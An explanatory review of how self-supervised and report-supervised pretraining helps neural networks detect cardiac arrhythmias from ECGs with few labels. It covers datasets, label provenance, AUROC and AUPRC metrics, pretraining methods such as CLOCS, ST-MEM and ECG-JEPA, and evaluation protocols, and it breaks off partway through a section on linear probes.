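# Detecting arrhythmias from ECGs with few labels: what pretraining gains and how reliable the results are for clinical use

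## The ECG, arrhythmias and the shortage of expert labels

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Doctors use it to find arrhythmias, which are disturbances in the rate, regularity or origin of the heartbeat. Neural networks can learn to recognise arrhythmias too, but training them usually takes thousands of ECGs with labels, the diagnoses or rhythms that count as correct answers. Pretraining aims to reduce the number of labelled ECGs needed. Researchers first train an encoder, the part of a network that turns an ECG into a list of numbers, on a large collection of ECGs that nobody has had to label for the purpose. They then adapt it to a particular task, such as recognising atrial fibrillation, with a much smaller set of labelled ECGs.

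### What an ECG records

On a normal trace, every heartbeat produces the same sequence of waves. A small P wave marks the activation of the atria, the heart's upper chambers. The tall, narrow QRS complex marks the activation of the ventricles, the lower chambers that do most of the pumping, and the T wave marks their recovery. Much of ECG reading is measuring the time between these waves. The RR interval, from one QRS complex to the next, gives the heart rate. The PR interval, normally 120 to 200 milliseconds, is the time an impulse takes to pass from the atria to the ventricles. A QRS complex normally lasts less than 120 milliseconds, and a wider one means the impulse took a slow route through the ventricles.

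A standard hospital ECG has 12 leads. Each lead is a voltage between points on the body, not a wire, and gives one view of the heart's activity. Six limb leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) come from electrodes on the arms and left leg, and six chest leads (V1 to V6) come from electrodes across the chest. Lead I is the voltage of the left arm relative to the right arm, and lead II is that of the left leg relative to the right arm. The other four limb leads can be calculated from these two (for example, III = II − I and aVR = −(I + II)/2), so only eight of the 12 leads are independent.

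Lead position matters more for some conditions than for others. Leads I, II and V2 face the side, lower and front walls of the left ventricle (Lewis, Chiu and colleagues, 2026, *MS-ECG-FM*), and a heart attack in one wall may change the signal only in the leads that face it. An arrhythmia alters the timing of beats, which shows in many leads. Lewis and colleagues give this as a likely reason their model lost less accuracy on arrhythmias than on most other conditions when they gave it only lead I or lead II.

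The hospital recording is also short. At a resting pulse of 70, ten seconds contain about 12 beats, which is enough to identify a rhythm present at that moment but misses arrhythmias that occur at other times. For intermittent arrhythmias, doctors use ambulatory monitors. A Holter monitor, a portable recorder with a few leads, typically runs for 24 hours and captures some 100,000 beats, and an adhesive patch can stay on for a week or two. With smartwatches and handheld recorders, the user starts a recording of about half a minute, usually of something close to lead I, when symptoms appear or the device prompts it. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer...* (Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues, 2026) lists other differences outside the hospital: electrode placement, consumer-grade hardware, and noise when no technician supervises the recording.

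### The arrhythmias in question

In atrial fibrillation, the atria quiver instead of contracting. The P waves disappear, and the RR intervals become irregular with no repeating pattern. In atrial flutter, a closely related arrhythmia, one impulse circles the atria around 300 times a minute. The ECG shows a regular saw-tooth line between the QRS complexes, and the pulse can be regular too because the ventricles often respond to every second or fourth circuit.

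Premature beats arrive before the next beat is due. If the early impulse starts in the atria, the QRS complex usually keeps its normal narrow shape. If it starts in the ventricles, the complex is wide and abnormally shaped, with no P wave before it. Most people have some premature beats, and single ones are usually harmless.

Heart block is a fault in conduction from the atria to the ventricles, and it has three degrees. In first-degree block, every impulse reaches the ventricles, but late, so the PR interval exceeds 200 milliseconds. In second-degree block, some P waves have no QRS complex after them. In third-degree, or complete, block, no impulses reach the ventricles, which beat at a slow backup rhythm, so the P waves and QRS complexes occur at separate rates.

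Ventricular tachycardia is the most dangerous rhythm on this list and can lead to cardiac arrest. It is a run of three or more beats that originate in the ventricles, and it appears on the ECG as wide QRS complexes at more than 100 a minute. Several of these signs are simple enough to express as numbers. For example, *ABMA*, a method for classifying arrhythmias from 12-lead ECGs, includes the spread of RR intervals as a sign of atrial fibrillation and the mean QRS duration to separate ventricular tachycardia from rhythms with narrow complexes.

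### Who assigns the labels

The oldest form of automatic labelling also relies on these measurements. Most hospital ECG machines contain a rule-based program that measures the intervals and prints statements such as "first-degree AV block" when the PR interval is above the limit. GE Healthcare's Marquette 12SL is a widely used example. In many hospitals, a physician then reviews and corrects the printout, which is called over-reading. When recordings last days, a technician is usually the first person to read them. For *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (2025), certified ECG technicians annotated 14,606 recordings beat by beat. The recordings averaged 14 days each, or about 560 years in total.

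None of these readers set out to produce training data, so another program often has to turn their reports into labels. *An Electrocardiogram Foundation Model Built on over 10 Million Recordings* (Li, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) describes how cardiologists and technicians annotated the ECGs in the Harvard-Emory ECG Database with help from 12SL, often by clicking on a category instead of typing. Li and colleagues searched the resulting text for fixed patterns, found 287 separate phrases, and with doctors' advice kept 150 as labels. They also point out that busy readers note only the few findings that matter, so a patient may have a diagnosis that the report omits and a text search cannot find. They therefore changed their training procedure to penalise the model less for giving a high probability to a label missing from the report.

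PTB-XL, a German collection that most of the field uses for testing, has the best-documented history, and its first reports came from both cardiologists and ECG machines, despite its reputation for expert labels. In *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*, Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020) found that 67% of the records had a first report from a cardiologist and 31% had one from the ECG machine; the rest had none. They could confirm that a human had checked 73.7% of the records. The true share is probably higher, because a second cardiologist reviewed a large part of the collection, but that cardiologist worked from the first report and so was not an independent judge. Software then converted the reports into standard codes and turned expressions of doubt into percentages, such as 15% for "cannot rule out" and 100% for "consistent with". Rhythm codes have no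 such percentage, and the data file shows a zero beside them, which a newcomer could easily misread as meaning that the rhythm is absent.

The origin of a label affects what a model learns from it. In *Beyond Machine Interpretation*, Kwak and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on physicians' over-reads with models trained on machine-read labels. The models trained on over-reads were consistently better, most clearly for rare but clinically important conditions.

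### Why expert labels are scarce

Training an ECG expert takes nearly ten years, counting medical school, residency and specialist training, according to Li and colleagues. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* reports that a small number of physicians read the vast majority of ECGs at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles between 2011 and 2023. Eight of them read more than three standard deviations above the average number of ECGs. In *A 12-lead electrocardiogram database for arrhythmia research covering more than 10,000 patients*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2020) cited the time experts need for long recordings as a reason to turn to machine learning.

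Examples of rare rhythms would remain scarce even if experts were paid to label more ECGs. The first release of PTB-XL had 21,837 ECGs, of which 1,514 were labelled atrial fibrillation, 73 atrial flutter, 16 third-degree heart block and 14 second-degree block. At that rate, an expert would have to read about 1.4 million ECGs to collect a thousand examples of third-degree block. PTB-XL's twelve rhythm labels do not include ventricular tachycardia. A routine ten-second ECG seldom coincides with an episode, and a patient who is having one needs treatment first. Wagner and colleagues surveyed other open datasets and listed two devoted to dangerous ventricular rhythms, with 22 and 35 recordings.

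Many existing labels are unavailable to researchers. Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a critique of how researchers test ECG models, note that many health systems hold large labelled collections but rarely share them because of patient privacy and institutional rules. For wearable devices, Coppola and colleagues found that manufacturers keep the large collections private, and that the public ones have labels for almost nothing except rhythm. The lack of other labels hurts arrhythmia research less than other cardiology research, but the public collections still cover few devices and few patients.

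Unlabelled recordings, by contrast, are plentiful. CODE, a Brazilian collection, contains 8.2 million ECGs, of which 5.9 million are unlabelled. Coppola and colleagues pretrained a model on 9.2 million ECGs from five countries without using any clinical labels.

### The main public datasets

Eight ECG collections supply most of the evidence on arrhythmias. CPSC refers to the China Physiological Signal Challenge and CinC to the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge, both public competitions. CSN stands for Chapman-Shaoxing-Ningbo, after the American university and the two Chinese cities whose institutions built it.

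| Dataset | Size | Leads and length | Source | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL | 21,799 ECGs, 18,869 patients | 12 leads, 10 s | Germany, 1989–1996 | 71 statements, 12 of them on rhythm; mostly human-checked |
| CPSC2018 | 6,877 ECGs | 12 leads, 5–72 s | China | 9 rhythm and waveform labels |
| CSN | 45,152 ECGs | 12 leads, 10 s | Hospitals in Shaoxing and Ningbo, China | Rhythm and waveform labels |
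| MIMIC-IV-ECG | About 800,000 ECGs, nearly 160,000 patients | 12 leads, 10 s | One Boston hospital, 2008–2019 | Machine reports; links to health records |
| Harvard-Emory | About 11.67 million ECGs, 2.17 million patients | 12 leads, 10 s | Hospitals in Boston and Atlanta | Machine statements and physicians' over-reads |
| MIT-BIH | 48 recordings, 47 people | 2 leads, 30 min | Holter monitors, Boston, 1975–1979 | About 109,000 beats, by cardiologists |
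| CinC 2017 | 8,528 public recordings | 1 lead, 9–60 s | AliveCor handheld recorder | Normal, atrial fibrillation, other rhythm, noise |
| Icentia11k | 11,000 patients | 1 lead, continuous | CardioSTAT patch, Canada | About 2 billion beats, plus rhythm |

The two largest serve mainly for pretraining. MIMIC-IV-ECG comes with the text that the ECG machines printed. Cardiologists' reports exist for a little over 600,000 of its ECGs, but Gow, Pollard and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV-ECG*, released only the links to them and left the text for a later publication. Pretraining on the reports in the open release therefore means using machine output. Koscova and colleagues describe three sets of annotations for the Harvard-Emory database: the original 12SL output, the output of a fresh run with newer software, and the physicians' over-reads. This database is still growing, and the table gives the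 size of version 5.0, as reported in *ECG Biometrics with ArcFace-Inception* (2026).

PTB-XL, CPSC2018 and CSN are the standard test datasets. Berger and colleagues surveyed 28 papers on ECG pretraining and found that 25 used at least one of the three, and 23 used PTB-XL. Part of PTB-XL's appeal is that it comes already divided into ten parts. Wagner and colleagues (2022), who published the current release, recommend using eight parts for training, one for tuning and one for the final test. All ECGs from one patient are in the same part, so a model cannot score well by recognising patients from its training data. The tuning and test parts contain only records known to have been checked by a human.

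MIT-BIH is by far the oldest and has a different purpose, classifying single beats. According to *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (2025), one of its two leads is usually a modified lead II, in which the QRS complex stands out, and the other is usually a modified V1. Its creators drew 23 recordings at random from 4,000 Holter recordings and chose the other 25 because they contained clinically important arrhythmias, according to *Explainable hybrid deep learning framework with Grad-CAM for heartbeat-level arrhythmia classification*. Arrhythmias are therefore far more common in it than on an ordinary ward. CinC 2017 and *Icentia11k Single Lead Continuous Raw Electrocardiogram Dataset* are the main public sources of recordings from portable devices. The handheld recorder in CinC 2017 approximates lead I, while the Icentia patch records a lead that matches none of the standard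 twelve.

### How researchers score a model

A model gives each ECG a score for each label, with a higher score indicating a higher predicted likelihood of the condition. The most common measure of how good these scores are is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random ECG with the condition scores higher than a random ECG without it. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

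If two of ten ECGs show atrial fibrillation and have the second- and third-highest scores, each outscores seven of the eight negative ECGs. There are 2 × 8 = 16 ways to pair a positive ECG with a negative one, and the positive scores higher in 14 of them, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875.

Macro-AUROC is the average of the AUROCs of all labels in a dataset. If just one of the same ten ECGs also shows third-degree heart block and ranks third for that label, it outscores seven of the nine others. The AUROC for that label is then 0.778, and the macro-AUROC over the two labels is 0.826. If that ECG ranked first instead, the macro-AUROC would be 0.938. Wagner and colleagues recommended macro-averaging for PTB-XL because pooling all the labels would let the most common ones dominate, and a label's frequency in a dataset reflects how the data were collected more than how common the disease is. However,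 macro-averaging gives a label with one positive example the same weight as a label with hundreds.

AUROC has another weakness when a condition is rare, which the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, helps to reveal. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the model finds. A common way to compute the area is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each true case. In the example, the first case of atrial fibrillation is the second alarm (precision 1/2) and the second case is the third alarm (precision 2/3), so the AUPRC is 0.58.

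If each of the eight negative ECGs is replaced with a hundred that have the same score, the AUROC stays at 0.875, because the proportion of correctly ordered pairs does not change. But a clinician checking the ECGs from the highest score down would see a hundred false alarms before the first true case. The precisions fall to 1/101 and 2/102, and the AUPRC falls to about 0.015.

The gap also appears in real results. For complete left bundle branch block, a conduction fault within the ventricles, Berger and colleagues found that two pretrained encoders had similar AUROCs (0.984 and 0.999) but very different AUPRCs (0.676 and 0.970). Random guessing gives an AUPRC about equal to the condition's prevalence, which is 0.2 in the first version of the example and 0.0025 in the second. An AUPRC from a ward full of arrhythmia patients therefore can't be compared directly with one from a screening programme.

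## How a network learns from unlabelled ECGs

In self-supervised pretraining, a network learns by solving a problem whose answer is already in the recording. A training program might hide part of an ECG and have the network fill it in, or present several pieces of ECG and have the network pick the two that came from the same patient. A formula called the loss measures how wrong each answer is, and the program adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce the loss. After training, researchers discard the parts of the network needed only for this problem and keep the rest, called the encoder. The encoder converts an ECG into a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, called an embedding.

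This process uses no diagnoses, so it helps with arrhythmias only to the extent that the invented problem and the diagnosis depend on the same features. To fill a gap in a regular rhythm, for instance, the network needs the RR interval, which a doctor also measures. Other problems train the encoder to discard features that a doctor looks for.

### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give similar embeddings to pieces of ECG that belong together and different embeddings to pieces that do not. Two pieces that belong together form a positive pair, which has nothing to do with a positive diagnosis. The other pieces are negatives. Most versions use a loss called InfoNCE or a close relative of it. For one piece of ECG, the anchor, it is:

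ℓ = −ln [ exp(s₊/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ]

s₊ is the similarity between the embeddings of the anchor and its positive partner, and sⱼ is the similarity between the embeddings of the anchor and candidate j. Σⱼ is a sum over all candidates, including the partner. Similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The temperature τ sets how strongly the loss magnifies small differences in similarity. The fraction in brackets works like the probability of picking the right partner, so the loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as it falls.

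Suppose the anchor is the first half of patient A's ECG. The candidates are its partner, the second half of the same ECG, with a similarity of 0.8, and ECGs from patients B, C and D, with similarities of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. At τ = 0.1, the four exponentials are about 2,981, 148, 7.4 and 0.4. The partner's share is 2,981/3,137, or 0.95, and the loss is 0.05. If B's similarity were 0.75 instead, its exponential would be 1,808, the partner's share would drop to 0.62 and the loss would rise to 0.48. Training would then push B's embedding away from A's and leave C and D almost untouched. The low temperature concentrates the push on the other patients' ECGs that are most similar to the anchor. At τ = 1, the original similarities would give the partner a share of only 0.37, and the push on B would be about a third stronger than the push on C.

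A similar ECG from another patient may show the same arrhythmia. The loss doesn't use diagnoses, so if patients A and B both have atrial fibrillation, it still pushes their embeddings apart.

*CLOCS* (Kiyasseh, Zhu and Clifton, 2020) used τ = 0.1 and defined positive pairs by patient. One version of the method pairs adjacent segments of a recording, another pairs different leads recorded at the same moment, and a third pairs pieces that differ in both segment and lead, such as lead II in the first segment and V2 in the second. Two recordings from the same patient also count as positives if they land in the same training batch, and everything from other patients is negative. *CLOCS* justifies this on the grounds that the heart's function rarely changes abruptly within seconds. It also notes that this reasoning fails for recordings made years apart and for conditions that show up in only a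 few leads.

Arrhythmias add a third case, because a premature beat changes the signal abruptly within seconds. If the beat falls in only one of the two segments, the encoder can lower its loss by leaving it out of the embedding. Atrial fibrillation that lasts for the whole recording does not cause this conflict, because the rhythm is irregular in both segments.

Pairing a patient's ECGs over longer periods increases the risk that the encoder loses rhythm information. In *Self-supervised contrastive learning enables robust electrocardiogram-based cardiac classification*, Dade, Bergquist and colleagues (2026) pretrained an encoder on 962,735 ECGs from the University of Utah and treated all of a patient's ECGs as positives. A patient who was in atrial fibrillation in March and in normal rhythm in June would supply a positive pair, and training would reward the encoder for keeping what stayed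 the same, such as the shape of the QRS complex, and dropping the rhythm. They tested the encoder on weak pumping of the heart and on high potassium, and neither test would reveal a loss of rhythm information.

Gopal, Han and colleagues (2021), in *3KG*, created their positive pairs by altering each ECG in ways that differences between bodies might produce. Their program takes these steps:

1. It converts the 12 leads into a vectorcardiogram, which traces the heart's electrical activity along three perpendicular axes.
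2. It rotates the trace by a random angle about each axis, as if the heart sat differently in the chest. The best setting allowed up to 45 degrees.
3. It stretches or shrinks the trace along each axis by a random factor of up to 1.5.
4. It converts the result back into 12 leads, with some loss of detail because three axes cannot hold everything in the original.
5. It sets half of each lead to zero.

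Doing this twice yields two altered copies of each ECG. The encoder processes every lead separately, so one ECG gives 24 embeddings and 276 positive pairs. Stronger alterations worked better than weaker ones. When Gopal and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a frozen encoder with 1% of the labels, rotations of up to 5 degrees gave an AUROC of 0.771 and rotations of up to 45 degrees gave 0.801. Adding scaling and masking raised it to 0.812. Compared with an encoder that started from random weights, the full method improved most on rhythm and conduction abnormalities.

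### Reconstructing hidden signal

Masked reconstruction needs no pairs and no altered copies. Na, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Masked Representation Learning to Capture Spatio-Temporal Relationship of Electrocardiogram*, chose it partly because even a simple alteration can change what an ECG means. Their model, ST-MEM, cuts each lead into short patches, so that a 12-lead ECG becomes a grid with one row per lead and one column per time step. The training program hides a random share of the patches. The encoder receives the visible ones, and a second network, the decoder, uses the encoder's output to redraw the missing ones. The loss is the average distance between the redrawn and the true signal:

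loss = (1/M) Σᵢ ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖

M is the number of hidden patches, xᵢ holds the true voltages in hidden patch i, and x̂ᵢ holds the decoder's version of them.

The redundancy between leads can make this problem too easy. If lead II is hidden at some moment while leads I and III are visible, the network can add them to recover it (II = I + III). Na and colleagues therefore had the decoder work on one lead at a time, so that information from the other leads could reach it only through the encoder, the part they wanted to train. They also tagged every patch with the name of its lead, which later allows the encoder to accept ECGs with fewer leads. They pretrained on 188,480 ten-second ECGs from the CSN collection and CODE-15, a public part of the Brazilian CODE collection, and discarded the decoder afterwards.

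A reconstruction loss measures errors in voltage, which are a poor guide to diagnostic importance. A P wave might be 0.1 millivolts tall and a QRS complex 1 millivolt. Many reconstruction methods use squared error, so the error at the peak of a missing P wave would be a hundredth of that at the peak of a missing QRS complex. Yet the P wave distinguishes atrial fibrillation and heart block from normal rhythm. Kim (2024) raised this objection in *Learning General Representation of 12-Lead ECG with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, and added that real recordings are noisy, so a network that must reconstruct them also has to reconstruct the noise.

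### Predicting embeddings

Kim's model, ECG-JEPA, predicts embeddings of the hidden signal instead of voltages. It divides each of the eight independent leads of a ten-second ECG into 50 intervals of 0.2 seconds, which gives 400 patches. Training hides the same intervals in every lead, so the model cannot fill a gap using another lead's signal from the same moment. One variant hides 60 to 70% of the intervals at random, and the other hides four blocks of about two seconds each, which may overlap.

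Training involves three networks. The teacher receives the complete ECG and produces an embedding for every patch. The student receives only the visible patches. The predictor takes the student's output and estimates the teacher's embeddings for the hidden patches. The loss adds up the absolute differences between the estimates and the teacher's embeddings:

loss = Σ over leads of (1/M) Σᵢ ‖ẑᵢ − zᵢ‖₁

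Here M is the number of hidden intervals, zᵢ is the teacher's embedding of a hidden patch, ẑᵢ is the predictor's estimate, and the subscript 1 means the formula sums absolute differences. Random noise is hard to predict, so the predictor's task is easier if the teacher leaves noise out of its embeddings.

This design is open to what researchers call collapse, where the student and the teacher both produce the same fixed list of numbers for every ECG. The loss would then be zero, but the encoder would be useless. ECG-JEPA avoids this by making the teacher a slow-moving average of the student, so that each training step moves the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's. *Self-Supervised Pre-Training with Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture Boosts ECG Classification Performance* (2024), which applies the same idea to ECGs, adds that the loss must not adjust the teacher directly.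 After training, only the student is kept, and the average of its patch outputs is an embedding of 768 numbers. Kim pretrained, without filtering out noise, on 174,140 ECGs from the collections that Na and colleagues had used.

Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) also predicts embeddings, but it predicts those of the near future and uses a contrastive loss. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2025) used CPC to build ECG-CPC, one of the smallest ECG foundation models. Foundation models are encoders pretrained on a large ECG collection so that they can be adapted to many tasks. In ECG-CPC, four convolutional layers slide small filters along the signal to turn it into a sequence of embeddings. Four S4 layers then keep a running summary of the sequence so far and use it to predict 14 steps ahead. The loss takes the correct future embedding as the positive and embeddings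 from other moments in the same recording as the negatives.

CLOCS takes its negatives from other patients, so an encoder can succeed by recognising the patient. Recognising the patient doesn't help in CPC, because every candidate comes from the same recording. The network instead needs to represent where in the heartbeat the signal is and what usually follows, which is closer to the information that defines an arrhythmia. ECG-CPC has 3.8 million weights and took three weeks to train on 10.7 million ECGs using a single graphics card.

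### Predicting cluster labels

HuBERT-ECG learns by a method taken from speech recognition. A clustering program first sorts short stretches of signal into numbered groups by similarity. The training program then hides some of the stretches. *FOUND-AF* (2026), a comparison of models for detecting atrial fibrillation, describes the network's task as predicting the group of each hidden stretch. For every stretch, the network outputs a probability for each group, and the loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the correct one. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11.

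The first set of groups is crude. In the speech version of the method, researchers train the network, run the clustering again on its internal outputs, and then train on the improved groups. *ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular Intelligence* (2026) describes HuBERT-ECG as refining its groups in the same way. In *HuBERT-ECG*, Coppola, Savardi and colleagues pretrained the model on 9.1 million 12-lead ECGs without using the patients' diagnoses, which covered 164 heart conditions.

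Group numbers hide small differences. If two P waves of slightly different widths fall into the same group, training does not reward the network for telling them apart. *QECGBERT* (Mohan, Ozek and colleagues, 2026) tries to preserve these differences. It gives P waves, QRS complexes, T waves and the flat line between them their own numbered units, and attaches continuous measurements of the waveform to each unit. It was trained on more than 800,000 ECGs from MIMIC-IV-ECG.

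Many models mix these methods. ECG-FM, for example, combines masked prediction with the segment pairs of CLOCS and also blanks out whole leads at random. Because models usually differ in network type and training data as well, comparing their scores reveals little about which pretraining task is best. *Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models* (Al-Masud and Strodthoff, 2026) removed most of these differences by training the same network with five tasks on up to 11 million ECGs. CPC performed slightly better than the embedding prediction in ECG-JEPA, and a relative of HuBERT ranked in the middle. Data2vec, in which a student predicts the averaged internal outputs of a teacher, performed worst. The source of the ECGs mattered less, as about 750,000 from the Harvard-Emory database and a similar number from MIMIC-IV-ECG gave largely similar results.

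### How preparation can erase a diagnosis

Contrastive training pushes the encoder to give both versions of an ECG in a positive pair the same embedding, so the encoder learns to ignore whatever was changed between them. Stretching time is the clearest danger for detecting arrhythmias. Stretching an ECG by 20% turns a fast heart rate of 110 beats a minute into a normal 92. It also lengthens a normal PR interval of 180 milliseconds to 216, which is first-degree heart block.

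Gopal and colleagues tested an existing recipe that cuts out a random piece of an ECG and resizes it. The technique was developed for photographs, where resizing an object doesn't change what it is. With all the training labels, a linear classifier reached an AUROC of 0.740 on an encoder pretrained this way, and 0.857 on an encoder pretrained by pairing different ECGs from the same patient. The two recipes differ in other ways, so resizing may account for only part of the gap.

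Masking can teach the encoder to ignore brief events. 3KG blanks half of each five-second lead in one continuous stretch, so a premature beat that lasts half a second is completely hidden from a given lead in about four copies out of ten. Copies with and without the beat then form positive pairs, and the encoder can reduce the loss by ignoring the beat. Masked reconstruction is less likely to have this effect, because a visible premature beat helps to predict the pause that often follows it. But when the beat is hidden in every lead, the best guess is usually an ordinary beat, and only the timing of the neighbouring beats suggests otherwise.

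Rotation changes the heart's electrical axis, the average direction of current flow. Gopal and colleagues argue that hearts naturally vary in orientation without much clinical consequence. But a marked shift of the axis to the left can point to a conduction fault, so Li and colleagues took the opposite approach and trained the wearable-device version of their model, ECGFounder, to recognise a shifted axis. In half of the cases, they replaced lead I with a view from another angle.

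Normalisation can remove useful information before pretraining starts. Li and colleagues subtract each recording's own mean and divide by its own standard deviation. After this, an ECG with QRS complexes 3 millivolts tall is identical to one of the same shape at 1 millivolt. Unusually high voltage is a sign of thickened heart muscle, so that diagnosis is affected most. The timing of the beats is unchanged, and most arrhythmias remain recognisable. The scaling in 3KG also discards absolute voltage, but it does not shift the signal, so the flat line between beats stays at zero.

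Filtering and cropping can also remove useful information. *ECG-NAT* (Gazeran, Soleymanbaigi and colleagues, 2026), a model based on masked reconstruction, keeps only frequencies between 0.5 and 40 hertz. This removes baseline drift and muscle noise, but it also blunts pacemaker spikes, which last only about a millisecond. For classification, the model uses the first ten seconds of longer recordings. Some recordings in CPSC2018 are much longer, so an arrhythmia that begins at second 15 would be missing from the input, but the recording would still be labelled with it.

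### Pretraining on reports and diagnoses

The methods described so far use the ECG signal and, at most, the patient's identity. Report-supervised pretraining also uses the conclusions that a person or a machine drew from the ECG. Hospitals already store these conclusions, so nobody has to label anything new.

The usual approach is again contrastive. *Zero-Shot ECG Classification with Multimodal Learning and Test-time Clinical Knowledge Enhancement* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents MERL, in which one network turns an ECG into an embedding and a language model does the same for its report. An ECG and its own report form the positive pair. In the worked example above, the anchor would be patient A's ECG and the candidates would be the reports of A, B, C and D. A model trained this way can classify ECGs without any labelled examples. A user enters a phrase such as "atrial fibrillation",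 and the model scores each ECG by how similar its embedding is to the phrase's. An earlier model, described in *Frozen Language Model Helps ECG Zero-Shot Learning* (2023), matched ECGs to machine-generated reports in the same way.

Reports make the problem of false negatives worse, because thousands of patients have nearly identical ones. If A's and B's reports both read "sinus rhythm, normal ECG", B's report describes A's heart as well as A's own does, yet the loss counts it as wrong. Pham, Saeed and Ma (2024) addressed this with the model D-BETA in *Boosting Masked ECG-Text Auto-Encoders as Discriminative Learners*. D-BETA learns to decide whether an ECG and a report belong together, and they draw each mismatched report from the 64 in the collection that are least similar to the ECG's own report. The model also learns to reconstruct hidden parts of both the ECG and the text.

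A single embedding for ten seconds of signal can also miss detail. MELP, introduced in *From Token to Rhythm* (Wang, Xu and Yu, 2025), matches ECGs with reports at three scales. It generates the words of the report from short pieces of waveform, pairs single sentences with groups of features that roughly correspond to heartbeats, and applies InfoNCE to the whole recording and the whole report. The middle scale suits premature beats, which occupy a small part of the trace and may appear in one sentence of the report.

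ECGFounder trains directly on the 150 diagnoses that Li and colleagues extracted from the Harvard-Emory annotations, without text matching. This is ordinary supervised learning on an unusually large scale, with 7.5 million training ECGs. Its loss is designed to allow for diagnoses that busy readers leave out. When the model gives probability p to a diagnosis that is missing from the record, the penalty is (1.5 − p)p². The slope of this penalty, 3p(1 − p), determines how strongly training pushes p down. It peaks at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 1, so a confident prediction that contradicts the record changes the weights very little. At p = 0.95 the slope is 0.14, compared with 20 under the standard loss, −ln(1 − p).

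Researchers do not agree on what to call this group. *Frozen Language Model Helps ECG Zero-Shot Learning* uses the term self-supervised for matching ECGs to reports, Al-Masud and colleagues call MERL and the similar model KED weakly supervised, and *Towards Generalizable Multimodal ECG Representation Learning with LLM-extracted Clinical Entities* calls its own use of reports supervised. The name affects how readers interpret a claim about few labels. Suppose a model learns to detect atrial fibrillation from 50 labelled ECGs. If it was pretrained on ECGs alone, those 50 are the only examples it has received with a diagnosis attached. A report-supervised model has already trained on every report in its collection that mentions atrial fibrillation, so the 50 labels mostly connect a category from its pretraining to a new output.

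Some direct evidence suggests that this earlier exposure matters. *Knowledge-enhanced Multimodal ECG Representation Learning with Arbitrary-Lead Inputs* (2025) compared the medical terms in the MIMIC-IV-ECG reports with the categories in the test datasets and found an overlap of about 12.7%. Both MERL and the study's new model did worse on categories outside the overlap. Those categories may also be rarer or harder to recognise, so exposure may not explain the whole difference.

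Reports also limit what an encoder learns. A model trained to match ECGs to the machine-written reports in MIMIC-IV-ECG learns the output of a rule-based program, including its mistakes. Lewis and colleagues point out that training with InfoNCE leads an encoder to keep only the information that an ECG and its report share, so it may drop signs of disease that are missing from the report. They therefore also trained MS-ECG-FM on heart ultrasound, chest X-ray and discharge reports. These extra reports should help less with detecting arrhythmias, because ECG machines routinely describe rhythm.

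The table lists the main models. The counts of parameters (adjustable weights) come from Al-Masud and colleagues, who counted only the part of each model that processes the ECG. A dash marks a model they did not include in their comparison.

| Model | Pretraining method | Pretraining data | Parameters | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOCS | Contrastive, by segment and lead | About 4,100 or 6,400 patients | – | Signal and patient identity |
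| 3KG | Contrastive, with altered copies | About 34,500 ECGs | – | Signal and recording identity |
| ST-MEM | Masked reconstruction | 188,480 ECGs | 90.3 million | Signal only |
| ECG-JEPA | Embedding prediction | 174,140 ECGs | 87.2 million | Signal only |
| ECG-CPC | Contrastive prediction of the future | 10.7 million ECGs | 3.8 million | Signal only |
| HuBERT-ECG | Masked prediction of cluster labels | 9.1 million ECGs | 97.2 million | Signal only |
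| ECG-FM | Masked prediction and contrastive | 1.5 million ECGs | 93.9 million | Signal only |
| MERL | ECG–report matching | About 800,000 ECGs | 4.6 million | Reports |
| KED | ECG–report matching | About 800,000 ECGs | 9.7 million | Reports |
| D-BETA | Matching and masked reconstruction | 779,891 ECGs | – | Reports |
| MELP | Matching at three scales | 760,618 ECGs | – | Reports |
| MS-ECG-FM | Matching to several kinds of report | 720,102 ECGs | – | ECG and other clinical reports |
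| ECGFounder | Classification | 7.5 million ECGs | 33.8 million | 150 recorded diagnoses |

A model pretrained without labels may still have been trained on recordings from the dataset used to test it. The pretraining data for HuBERT-ECG and ECG-FM include PTB-XL and CPSC2018, and ECG-JEPA and ST-MEM were both pretrained on CSN. An encoder pretrained on a hospital's recordings may have adapted to that hospital's equipment and patients, even if the training data included no diagnoses.

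## Linear probes and fine-tuning: what each test measures

Before a pretrained encoder can identify arrhythmias, researchers must attach a classifier, called a head, and train it on labelled ECGs. During this training, they can freeze the encoder's weights or train them too. This choice can matter as much as the choice of encoder. On the rhythm labels of PTB-XL, ECG-FM had an AUROC of 0.865 when Al-Masud and colleagues froze its weights and 0.959 when they trained them.

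### The four protocols

A linear probe takes four steps:

1. Freeze the encoder and pass every labelled ECG through it.
2. Reduce the output to one embedding per ECG. If the encoder produces an embedding for each patch of signal, this usually means averaging them.
3. Train a linear classifier on the embeddings.
4. Keep the version of the classifier that scores best on the tuning ECGs, and measure its performance on the test ECGs.

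The classifier gives label k the probability

pₖ = σ(wₖ · z + bₖ), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ)

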